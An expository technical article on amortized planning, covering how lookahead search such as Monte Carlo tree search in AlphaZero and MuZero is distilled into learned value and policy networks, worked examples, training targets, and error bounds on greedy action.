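# Replacing lookahead search with learned value estimates when an AI system is deployed

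## Lookahead search, value functions and policies

Lookahead search chooses an action by using a model of the world to work out what the possible actions would lead to. A chess program does this when it simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. Much of AI's progress in board games came from programs that combine lookahead search with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training program tunes on examples. The network learns from the results of the search during training. Developers can then deploy it with a smaller search, or with none, so that the system acts on what the network has learned. In this approach, called amortized planning, the planning takes place during training, and a network evaluation that takes little computation replaces it at deployment.

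Replacing search with learned value estimates affects how well a system performs, and it may also affect how well people can check it. A search builds a tree of possible futures with scores attached, and an overseer (a person or program that checks what a system does and why) can in principle inspect that tree. A network without a search outputs only a move or a number. Whether this makes it harder to notice that a system has learned the wrong goal is an open question, and the answer depends on what the search and the network each contribute to a decision.

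Game programs have long combined a search function, which simulates the lookahead many human players do in their heads, with an evaluation function, which assigns a score to a position (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, kept the search but used neural networks to guide it.

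### States, actions, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines the usual formal setting, the Markov decision process, by five components. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions, where a state is the situation at one moment, such as a chess position. A transition function T(s,a,s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s,a,s′) gives the number the agent receives as reward for that step. Finally, a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by three steps counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the present state and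 action, not on earlier history.

Board games are a simple case because the only reward comes at the end (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and doesn't need to be discounted.

A model is anything that simulates the transitions and rewards, exactly or approximately. The rules of chess are an exact model of what a move does to the board. They do not determine which reply the opponent will choose, so a search has to make an assumption, usually that the opponent plays well.

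A policy, written π, is a rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates how well things will go. The state value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onward if the agent follows π:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s.

The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

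The two kinds of value differ in what an agent can do with them. Given accurate action values for the best possible policy, the agent compares Q(s,a) across the available actions and takes the highest. State values do not permit this. A state-value network that receives a chess position returns one number for that position, say +0.2, and the number is the same whichever move the player is considering. To rank the moves, the program must know which position each of them produces, and then compare

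Σ T(s,a,s′) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

for each action a, where the sum runs over the possible next states. Both T and R belong to the model. An agent that has learned only V and has no model therefore cannot choose. Developers get round this by learning Q, or by training a separate policy that picks the actions while V serves only to improve it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Classical chess programs use minimax search. They score the positions at the end of each line, then carry the scores back to the current position, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in computer Go in 2006, samples only some lines. Plaat describes this as a shock to researchers brought up on the principle of trying every move.

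MCTS grows a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. It does this by running simulations, each a single pass from the current state down to a new state and back. *Beyond Games* (Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt, 2023), a review of 129 articles on MCTS with neural networks outside games, divides the pass into four phases. The phases work as follows in the version of MCTS that AlphaZero uses, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

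1. Selection. Starting at the root, which is the current state, the program follows branches down the tree until it reaches a leaf, a node with no branches below it yet. At each node it takes the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s)/(1+N(s,a)).
2. Expansion. The program adds the actions available at the leaf as new branches, with their visit counts and values set to zero.
3. Evaluation. The network receives the leaf state and returns two things: a probability for each action, which becomes P on the new branches, and an estimate v of the state's value.
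4. Backup. The program carries v back up the path. On every branch it passed through, it raises the visit count by one and recalculates the average value. In a two-player game a number that is good for one side is bad for the other, so the sign has to alternate as the turn does.

In the selection rule, Q(s,a) is the average value returned by earlier simulations that took action a from state s, and P(s,a) is the network's prior probability for that action. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the search took action a from it, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have led to high values so far. The second term favours actions that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried, and this term shrinks as N(s,a) grows. The search can still choose an action with a low prior once the alternatives have returned low values.

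Older versions of MCTS evaluated a leaf without a network, by playing the game out to the end, in the simplest case with random moves, and using the result as the leaf's value.

When the program has used all its simulations, it plays the most visited action at the root or picks one with probability proportional to its visit count. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, since an action tried once may have a high average by luck. The search then starts again at the next state, and its results for one position do not automatically carry over to others.

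### AlphaZero's training loop and MuZero's learned model

The network improves the search, and the search produces better training targets for the network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe this process for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started with a randomly initialised network and the rules of the game, then played against itself, running 800 simulations before each move. For every position in these games, the policy was trained to match the search's visit proportions, and the value was trained to predict the final result. The updated network then guided the searches in the next games.

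The loop works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network would using its raw probabilities alone. By learning to imitate the search, the network gains part of that advantage and guides the next search better. DeepMind (2017) described the same cycle in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, where each iteration improves the system slightly and the quality of the self-play games rises as well.

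Most of the computation goes into producing the training targets. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation machine-learning chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks. The chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. An operator who later runs the trained network without search still benefits from the search done during training.

AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain that its search uses the rules to find the state that follows a move, to list the legal moves at each node, and to recognise the end of the game. Their program MuZero replaces these uses of the rules with a model that it learns from experience. One function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. A second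 takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A third takes any hidden state and returns a policy and a value. MuZero's search is much like AlphaZero's, but it moves through hidden states instead of board positions.

MuZero's designers trained its model to predict reward, policy and value over five steps at a time, not to reproduce the board or the screen. They put no other constraint on what the hidden states represent. So although the branches of its search tree are recognisable moves, the nodes need not correspond to positions a person would recognise. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree, and its search may continue past the end of a game. Even so, it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it set a record on a set of 57 Atari games.

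### How much search to run at deployment

A trained network of this kind does not fix how much search goes with it. The operator chooses, and the choices lie on one scale of computation per decision:

- Policy alone. The network evaluates the current state once and the system takes the most probable action. This needs no model. In MuZero it is what a search with a budget of one simulation amounts to, since that simulation only evaluates the root.
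- One-step value lookup. The system compares value estimates for the immediate options and takes the best. With state values, it needs a model to produce each next state and one evaluation for each. With action values, it needs no model.
- A few simulations. The search has time to follow up the likeliest moves and perhaps a reply or two. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 50 simulations per search in the Atari games.
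- Many simulations. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training. In its matches it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, which comes to nearly five million positions for a single move.

The first two settings count as searchless play because the system builds no tree beyond the immediate options. When the system does search, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of simulations, because each one calls the network about once.

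The choice of setting can change which move is chosen. Suppose a player has two moves, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The value estimate is +0.4 for the position after A and +0.1 for the position after B, both from the player's side. The estimate for A is too high, because the opponent has a reply that leads to a position worth −0.6. The opponent's best reply to B leaves the value at +0.1.

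Without search, the system picks A whether it uses the policy or the one-step lookup. The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and the lookup gives A a value of +0.4 and B +0.1. A two-step minimax search also evaluates the opponent's replies, and scores each move as if the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. A is then worth −0.6 and B is worth +0.1, so the search picks B.

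MCTS arrives at B more gradually. The table shows the selection rule with c set to 1, assuming that every simulation that goes deeper than A reaches the strong reply and returns −0.6. It starts with the second simulation because the first evaluates only the root.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Branch taken | Value brought back | Visits so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | +0.4 | 1, 0 |
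| 3 | 0.89 | 0.42 | A | −0.6 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.52 | B | +0.1 | 2, 1 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | B | +0.1 | 2, 2 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.32 | A | −0.6 | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.34 | B | +0.1 | 3, 3 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | B | +0.1 | 3, 4 |

The search finds the bad reply in its third simulation, but a program that stopped after the sixth would still play A. B takes the lead at the eighth and keeps it. The switch takes this long because the prior keeps sending simulations back to A and the mistaken +0.4 stays in A's average, which is about −0.27 after three visits. More simulations dilute the error, and in the limit the method converges on the minimax answer.

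The search helped here because the value estimate after A was wrong and the estimate one move later was right. If the network had already learned that the position after A is worth −0.6, the one-step lookup would have chosen B without a tree. Someone checking the decision can find the reply that counts against A in the tree, but the searchless outputs (0.7 and 0.3, or +0.4 and +0.1) do not indicate that such a reply exists.

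### Why developers drop the search

The most obvious reason to replace search is to save computation at deployment. Kemmerling and colleagues contrast a learned policy, which takes a lot of computation to train but almost none per decision, with MCTS in its original form, which needs no training but has to search at every decision. If a system makes a great many decisions, training once is more practical than searching each time.

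The delay from search can matter even when computation is plentiful. MuZero's 800-simulation searches in Go took about a tenth of a second each, which is fast enough for a board game but too slow for a controller that has to act a hundred times a second.

The hardest obstacle is the lack of a usable model. Schrittwieser and colleagues name robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where planning methods could not be applied directly, because they require known rules or an accurate simulator. Learned models have extended planning to some new tasks. Mandhane and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used MuZero to choose video compression settings and cut file sizes by 6.28% on average at the same picture quality. But that task has well-defined settings to choose from and a result that a program can measure. An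 assistant that drafts a contract or answers a customer has neither a short list of actions nor a simulator of how people will respond, which makes it hard for a tree search to list the options and predict their results.

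## Amortized planning and how a search is distilled into a network

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many later uses. Statisticians apply the word to a way of doing inference. Suppose a hospital wants, for each patient's test results x, a probability distribution over an unobserved quantity z, such as the severity of an illness. The exact distribution p(z|x) is often too costly to compute, so a statistician approximates it with a simpler distribution q, whose shape depends on a few adjustable numbers λ. One approach looks for the best λ for each patient separately:

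λ*(x) = argmin_λ KL(q_λ(z) ‖ p(z|x)).

Here argmin_λ means the λ that makes the expression smallest. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two match. Amortized inference instead trains a single network f, with parameters φ, to output a good λ for any patient:

φ* = argmin_φ E_x[KL(q_{f_φ(x)}(z) ‖ p(z|x))],

where E_x averages over many patients. Training costs far more than any single fit, but each new patient then takes only one evaluation of the network.

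The same contrast applies to choosing actions. Direct optimization spends its computation on the case at hand, as MCTS does when it builds a new tree for every position. Amortized optimization learns a map from cases to solutions and then applies the map. In amortized planning, a planner supplies the solutions. If search(s) stands for what a lookahead search returns from state s, and D is a collection of states, then the developer looks for network parameters

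θ* = argmin_θ E_{s∼D}[ℓ(f_θ(s), search(s))].

Distillation trains the network to reduce the loss ℓ, which grows as the network's output differs more from the search's. At deployment, a direct optimizer can improve its answer by computing for longer, whereas an amortized policy can only generalize from the states in D.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, as the teacher. Labelling their training positions took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. Their largest network needed about 57 milliseconds per position, against 1.5 seconds for Stockfish as they used it. At these speeds, the network would have to play roughly 520 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took, not counting the time spent training it.

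### Memorization, human imitation and model-free learning

A table of stored solutions could also replace search and use less computation, but it would work only for the states in the table. Chess is a good test of whether a network does more than this, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on new games, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. For a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%, yet their largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, each of which required getting the whole sequence of moves right.

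Variety in the training positions matters a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, so the network saw common openings only a handful of times. When they instead trained a small model on positions at their natural frequencies, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. When the positions came from only 10,000 games, models with at least seven million parameters began to overfit, matching the training positions at the expense of new ones.

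A network can be trained to imitate people with the same loss, using labels from a different source. Maia, a chess network that Ruoss and colleagues discuss, was trained on 12 million human games to predict the move a player of a given level would make, so predicting a typical human blunder counts as correct. Ruoss and colleagues also took their positions from human games, but they used Stockfish to label them, regardless of the move the human played next. The distinction is weaker when the humans are experts, since a grandmaster's move comes partly from the grandmaster's own lookahead. The practical difference is that developers can run a search program on any state, as often as they like.

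Ordinary model-free reinforcement learning is also amortized optimization, because it produces a map from states to actions, but its targets don't come from a planner. In Q-learning, the best-known method, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches the next state s′. The algorithm then moves Q(s,a) toward r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent learns about the actions it takes, whereas a search can also assess actions the agent never takes.

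AlphaZero uses both kinds of target. Its policy learns to copy the search, while its value function learns from game results. Both players in those games searched before every move, so the value function estimates how a position turns out when both players search.

### Borderline cases

A one-step value lookup still compares options before choosing one, so it performs a direct optimization one move deep. Everything beyond that move comes from the learned values, so the lookup counts as amortized planning with a small direct remainder. That remainder can still be slow. Ruoss and colleagues timed Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Its value network took 117 milliseconds to choose a move by lookup, because it evaluated the legal moves one after another, while a search of 400 simulations took the same engine 116 milliseconds.

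Stockfish has a learned evaluation but also searches very deeply. According to Ruoss and colleagues, its evaluation network was trained on value estimates from an earlier version of Stockfish, which relied on chess knowledge that people had written into it. The evaluation is therefore amortized, but the engine as a whole is not an example of amortized planning as this section uses the term, because it still relies on search at deployment.

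*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) is the hardest case to classify. Its agent learns how to use a model of the world, whereas MCTS follows a fixed procedure. Before each real action, the agent takes 19 imagined steps inside a learned model. At each imagined step, it chooses an action to try and decides whether to return to the current real state and try another sequence of actions. Only real actions earn reward, so the agent learns to choose imagined steps that help it act well. It also receives running statistics much like those in an MCTS tree, such as the average and best result so far for each action.

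Chung and colleagues tested Thinker on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent solved about 95% of levels after 50 million frames of training. MCTS on the same learned model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent's performance with 20 steps. Thinker tended to follow one line deeply and start again when the line went badly, for instance after it imagined a box permanently stuck. Performance fell sharply when random imagined actions replaced the learned ones, which is good evidence that the agent had learned which futures to examine.

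Thinker has not replaced lookahead, because it still predicts the results of its actions before it acts. Training has instead amortized the decision of where to search. The system also contains an amortized planner in the strict sense, a second policy that Chung and colleagues trained to reproduce the agent's real actions without any imagined steps. Across 57 Atari games, this "base policy" reached a median score of 160% of the human level, compared with 261% for the full agent.

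### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes, in general form, the training loop that AlphaZero also follows. It calls the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice learns from the expert's searches and then guides the next ones. One difference is that AlphaZero searches before every move of a training game, whereas here the apprentice plays the game without search and the expert searches afterwards from the positions it reached.

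*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places expert iteration within approximate policy iteration, an older family of algorithms that repeatedly improve a policy and then fit a function to the improved version. The older algorithms usually look one step ahead to find an improvement, while expert iteration looks many steps ahead. Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much the next apprentice can gain, and that the accuracy of the copying determines how much of that gain it gets.

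They compared two targets for the copying, using the connection game Hex on a 9×9 board and an MCTS teacher with 10,000 simulations per move. One target is the move a* that the search finally chose:

L = −log π(a*|s).

The other is the share of visits that each move received:

L = −Σ_a [N(s,a)/N(s)] · log π(a|s).

In the earlier example, the network gave move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and after eight simulations the search had visited A three times and B four times. With the chosen-move target, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and it reaches zero only when the network gives B all the probability. With the visit-count target, the loss is about 0.84, and its lowest possible value is 0.68, which the network reaches by giving A 0.43 and B 0.57. An error between two moves that the search found hard to separate raises this loss only slightly, so the network can use its capacity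 for decisions where one move is much better.

In the Hex experiment, networks trained on the two targets predicted the teacher's move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% for chosen moves and 47.7% for visit counts. Yet the visit-count network was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. A network's strength evidently depends on more than how often it predicts the teacher's move, because some wrong predictions hurt its play far more than others.

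The trained network also improved the search it had been trained to imitate. MCTS guided by the network beat plain MCTS in 97% of games, although evaluating the network roughly halved the search speed. MCTS with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

Most later systems add a value term. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, write the general loss as a sum over positions of

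ℓ_π(network policy, search policy) + λ_v · ℓ_v(network value, value target),

where λ_v sets the weight of the value term. The value target can be the search's own estimate or the result of the game. AlphaZero uses the result z and a squared error, (z − v)². Anthony and colleagues could not afford this. They calculated that a value network would need more than 100,000 independent games, too many to play with a slow search, so they trained it on games that the apprentice had played without one.

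Developers can also sharpen the visit counts before training the network to match them. The program raises each count to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For two moves with three and four visits, T = 1 gives targets of 0.43 and 0.57, and T = 0.5 gives 0.36 and 0.64. As T approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the most-visited move.

### ChessBench and its three targets

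Expert iteration improves its teacher during training. Ruoss and colleagues instead used a fixed teacher that was already very strong, the chess engine Stockfish, which turns distillation into ordinary supervised learning. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains the about 530 million distinct positions from ten million games played on the website Lichess in February 2023. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the state value of each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion action values.

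Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted them into winning percentages with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · score)).

An advantage of one pawn comes to about 59%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trained the network to predict the bin, spreading part of each label over neighbouring bins so that near misses were penalized less than large errors. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with up to 270 million parameters. Each network learned one of three targets.

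- Action values. The network receives a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's value for that move. To play, the program evaluates every legal move and takes the highest.
- State values. The network receives a position and predicts its value. To play, the program generates the position after each legal move and takes the one that is worst for the opponent, whose turn it then is.
- Best moves. The network receives a position and predicts the move that Stockfish rated highest, with the same loss as the chosen-move target in Hex. To play, the program takes the most probable move.

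Ruoss and colleagues used small networks of nine million parameters to compare the targets. Ratings in the table are relative to the best-move network in the same column.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
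| Best moves | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Training on action values gives no advantage over training on state values when the number of labels is equal. Action values do far better without that control because one position yields about 30 of them but only one state value. Training on best moves gives much worse results in both comparisons. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is because the network trains only on the best actions and gets no information about the others. For example, a best-move label doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game at once.

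Better training labels did not help the small network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish half a second per label, ten times the usual limit, the network's puzzle accuracy was 83.3%, against 84.0% with the usual limit. At that size, the network's ability to imitate Stockfish limited the result more than the quality of the labels did.

The labels also omitted some of what the search had found. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such position as a 100% win, which gave the network no basis for preferring a mate in three to a mate in five. In won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans and occasionally failed to win. To address this, the researchers called Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Their largest model, which reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, therefore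 still relied on search in some won positions.

### Distilling value estimates with small search budgets

Chess engines can search millions of positions per move, but many simulators are too slow to search more than a few. With so short a search, visit counts are a poor record of what it found. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) argue in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* that when there are many bad actions, a short search will spend most of its visits on them. A network that copies the visit counts learns to favour those actions and directs the next search back to them.

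Their method, SAVE (Search with Amortized Value Estimates), copies the values instead. The network's estimate Q_θ(s,a) serves as the starting value for each action, as though the search had already visited it once. MCTS then updates these values, and the network learns to match the result through an amortization loss:

L_A = −Σ_a p_MCTS(a) · log p_θ(a).

A softmax function converts the search's values into the probabilities p_MCTS and the network's values into p_θ, giving each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. SAVE adds this loss to the usual Q-learning loss so that the network also learns from real experience.

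The example with A and B shows why the choice of target matters most when the search is short. After the sixth simulation, the search had visited A three times and B twice. A visit-count target would give A 0.6 and B 0.4, which would teach the network to prefer the worse move. The average values already favored B, although the visit counts did not yet. They were −0.27 for A and +0.1 for B, and a softmax of these gives A 0.41 and B 0.59.

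Hamrick and colleagues built a test called Tightrope to isolate the effect. An agent must cross a chain of 11 states, each with 100 available actions, a large share of which end the attempt. When most actions ended the attempt and the search was short, an AlphaZero-style agent that learned from visit counts had trouble remembering which actions were safe, especially if reward came only at the end. SAVE was much more reliable. Both methods solved the task with larger search budgets, so this evidence against learning from visit counts applies only to short searches.

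They also tested the method on tasks in which the agent builds structures from blocks, with up to tens of thousands of possible actions at each step. SAVE ran ten simulations per action during training, so it had about ten times as many transitions as a model-free agent with the same amount of real experience. Model-free agents that trained for ten times as long still did worse, so the search had contributed more than extra data.

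A squared error between the network's values and the search's values gave worse results than the softmax version. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that this is because values from a short search are noisy, so their relative sizes are more trustworthy than the exact numbers. They also suggest that a network has more capacity for good actions when it doesn't have to represent bad ones precisely.

In robotics, a command is a set of continuous numbers, such as the torque at each joint, so there is no list of moves to count visits over. The planner usually optimizes a whole sequence of commands u₁, u₂, … using a model of the robot's motion. The network then learns to output the planner's command in each state, for instance by minimizing Σ_t ‖f_θ(s_t) − u_t‖². Squared error can produce a bad command when two different commands are equally good. If the planner sometimes steers left of an obstacle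 and sometimes right, the network can learn the average of the two commands, which leads straight into the obstacle.

The planner may also use information that the network will lack, such as the exact position of an object that the robot sees only through a camera. Guided policy search, a family of methods developed for robots, deals with this by alternating between two steps. The planner improves its sequences, with a penalty for straying from what the network currently does, and the network then trains on the new sequences. The penalty makes the planner's solutions somewhat worse so that the network can reproduce them.

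### Why the search's choice can be wrong for the copy

A distilled network can match its teacher closely and still play worse than it could. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two mismatches between copying a search and playing without one. The first is in the training target. The network learns to predict how a search distributes its visits, but at deployment it should choose the move that gives it the best chance of winning without search.

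Part of the discrepancy comes from exploration, the visits that MCTS makes to moves it has rarely tried. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* that a policy trained on visit counts also learns to explore. If it samples its moves, it will sometimes play one that the search tried only to rule it out. They trained policies on the search's value estimates instead. Across a range of board games, these policies were at least as strong as ones trained on visit counts, and significantly stronger in some games. They also concentrated their probability on fewer moves.

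Even a search with no exploration in its output could teach the wrong move, because the best move depends on who plays the rest of the game. Suppose one move leads to a winning attack that needs ten exact moves in a row, and another leads to a simple endgame that a player would win 70% of the time with or without search. A player with search finds all ten moves, so it should attack. A player without search that finds each move with probability 0.9 completes the attack only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so it should choose the endgame, but it will attack if it copies the search.

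Soemers and colleagues chose the opposite side of this trade-off. Their training objective scores each move as if MCTS will make all the other moves in the game. They wanted people to be able to read good strategy from the policies, and a policy trained on its own results would learn to avoid strong lines it could not play well. Avoiding those lines is sensible for a network that will play without search.

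Miłosz and colleagues found a sign of the mismatch in a network that Leela Chess Zero's developers had trained on visit counts and game results. The network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, so it may have learned which moves deserve attention without learning which one to play. But ordinary copying errors would also produce many near misses, so this doesn't prove that the target was at fault.

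### States the teacher never visited

The other mismatch concerns the states in the training data. If the teacher played the training games, the network learned from positions that strong play leads to. At deployment, its own mistakes lead to positions unlike those, where further errors are more likely. If, say, 2% of its moves are ones the teacher would never make, the chance of at least one such move over 40 moves is about 55%.

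Hamrick and colleagues describe a related problem that affects actions within a single state. Suppose the network overrates action a. During training, the search shows that a is bad, so the agent takes a′ instead. Q-learning then updates the value of a′, but nothing corrects the network's estimate of a because the agent never takes it. The error does no harm while the search runs, but if the search is removed, the agent will take a.

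The block-stacking experiments support this. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of their agent that chose its actions by search but was trained without the amortization loss. When they reduced the search budget to zero at test time, its performance collapsed. Very large budgets could also make it worse, because the search used the network's poor value estimates to score the last state in each sequence it explored. With the amortization loss, the network learned from the search's value estimates for both a and a′, and the agent did much better.

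ChessBench is less exposed to this problem than AlphaZero's training games. Its positions come from games between people of ordinary strength, who make many mistakes, and its action-value labels cover every legal move, including terrible ones. But the network's mistakes may differ from human mistakes and lead to positions unlike those in the dataset.

### Training on the copy's own play

A direct remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a procedure from research on imitation learning. The network plays, the teacher labels the positions the network reaches, and the program adds these examples to the old ones for the next round of training.

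Anthony and colleagues used it in the Hex experiment. They began with 100,000 positions from games played by MCTS and added three batches of 100,000 from the network's own play. The network gained 120 Elo points and then won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, which makes the two about equal. The experiment does not separate the benefit of better-chosen positions from the benefit of having four times as many. The network also generated positions much faster than the search could.

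Molfetta and colleagues apply the same principle to language models. A student model writes its own answers to board-game problems, and a teacher model with access to a record of the search guides each step of those answers.

DAgger requires a teacher that can label new positions on demand, and it leaves the target as it was. Reinforcement learning without search changes both. Miłosz and colleagues took the Leela network and had it play against itself with one evaluation per position and no tree, so that it trained on positions that searchless play reaches and learned from how well searchless play turned out. After a move from s to s′, they calculated an advantage

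A(s,a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v is the expected score for the player whose turn it is, between 0 and 1. The term 1 − v(s′) converts the opponent's prospects back into the player's own. A positive advantage means that the move turned out better than the network had expected, and training raises its probability.

On its own, this procedure tends to narrow the network's play until the network almost stops trying alternatives. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty, β · KL(π_base ‖ π_θ), where π_base is the original network's policy, π_θ is the policy in training and β sets the weight. The penalty becomes very large if the new policy drops a move that the original considered promising. Visit counts are an unreliable guide to the single best move, but here they serve as a good shortlist of moves worth trying.

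The retrained network solved more puzzles and became slightly stronger. Its improvements came from moves that the original network had ranked just below its first choice. This kind of training can raise a move's probability only after the network has played the move and received the result, so retraining did not recover winning moves that distillation had left with a probability below about 0.05.

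## When lookahead corrects a value estimate and when it makes it worse

In the earlier example with moves A and B, search helped because the value estimate one move later was right, but later estimates can also be wrong. Unless a search reaches the end of the game, the program still has to evaluate the last positions in the tree with its learned value function, so search replaces errors near the current state with errors further ahead. Whether this improves the estimate depends on where the errors are and how accurate the model is.

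### The most that a wrong estimate can cost

Suppose that a value function V is never off by more than ε. That is, |V(s) − V\*(s)| ≤ ε for every state s, where V\* is the value under the best possible policy. An agent acts greedily on V if it always takes the action with the highest

R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′),

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward. This is the one-step value lookup. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that the greedy agent's expected discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most

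2γε/(1−γ),

whichever state it starts from. Their result tightens, by a factor of γ, one that the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987.

The proof starts from the state where the greedy agent loses the most. Call that loss L, the best action there a, and the greedy action b. The agent chose b, so b's score must be at least as high as a's. The score for a can be too low by at most γε and the score for b too high by at most γε, so choosing b over a loses at most 2γε if the agent plays perfectly from then on. Because the agent instead keeps playing greedily, it can lose up to L more from the next state onward, which is γL after discounting. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

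With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, a single choice can lose up to 0.19. Over all future steps, such losses can add up to 20 times that, or 3.8, because 1/(1−γ) = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible total is 20, so an error of 0.1, or 0.5% of that range, can lead to a loss of 3.8, or 19% of it.

The loss in this small example comes close to the limit. An agent pays 0.18 per step to rent a storage unit it doesn't need, and it can cancel for free at any time. The true value is 0 whether or not it is renting, since a renter can cancel at once. Suppose the value function gives +0.1 to renting and −0.1 to having cancelled. Keeping the unit then scores −0.18 + 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.085, while cancelling scores 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.095. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never cancels and its total discounted loss is 0.18 × 20 = 3.6.

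For an agent that acts on action values, the limit is slightly higher, 2ε/(1−γ), because the error affects the whole score and not only its discounted part. Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of discounted reward can mean complete failure at the task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

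### What exact lookahead adds

In h-step lookahead, the agent works out the best plan for the next h actions, using V to score the states where the plan ends. It takes the first action of that plan and then plans again from the next state. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that this is the same as acting greedily on an improved value function, which comes from backing V up h−1 times. A backup B replaces each estimate with the best one-step score:

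B(V)(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)].

Backing up V\* leaves it unchanged. For any other V, the backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ or better, because the reward in the bracket is exact and the error in V(s′) counts only γ times. Taking the maximum cannot make the largest error bigger. After h−1 backups the error is therefore at most γ^(h−1)·ε, and putting this into Singh and Yee's bound gives

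2γ^h·ε/(1−γ).

With the same numbers as before, the limit falls from 3.8 at h = 1 to about 2.4 at h = 10 and about 0.31 at h = 50. Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst-case limit. In the storage example, the agent loses nothing with two-step lookahead, although the limit at h = 2 is still 3.6. The best plan that starts by keeping the unit scores −0.26 and cancelling scores −0.09, so the agent cancels.

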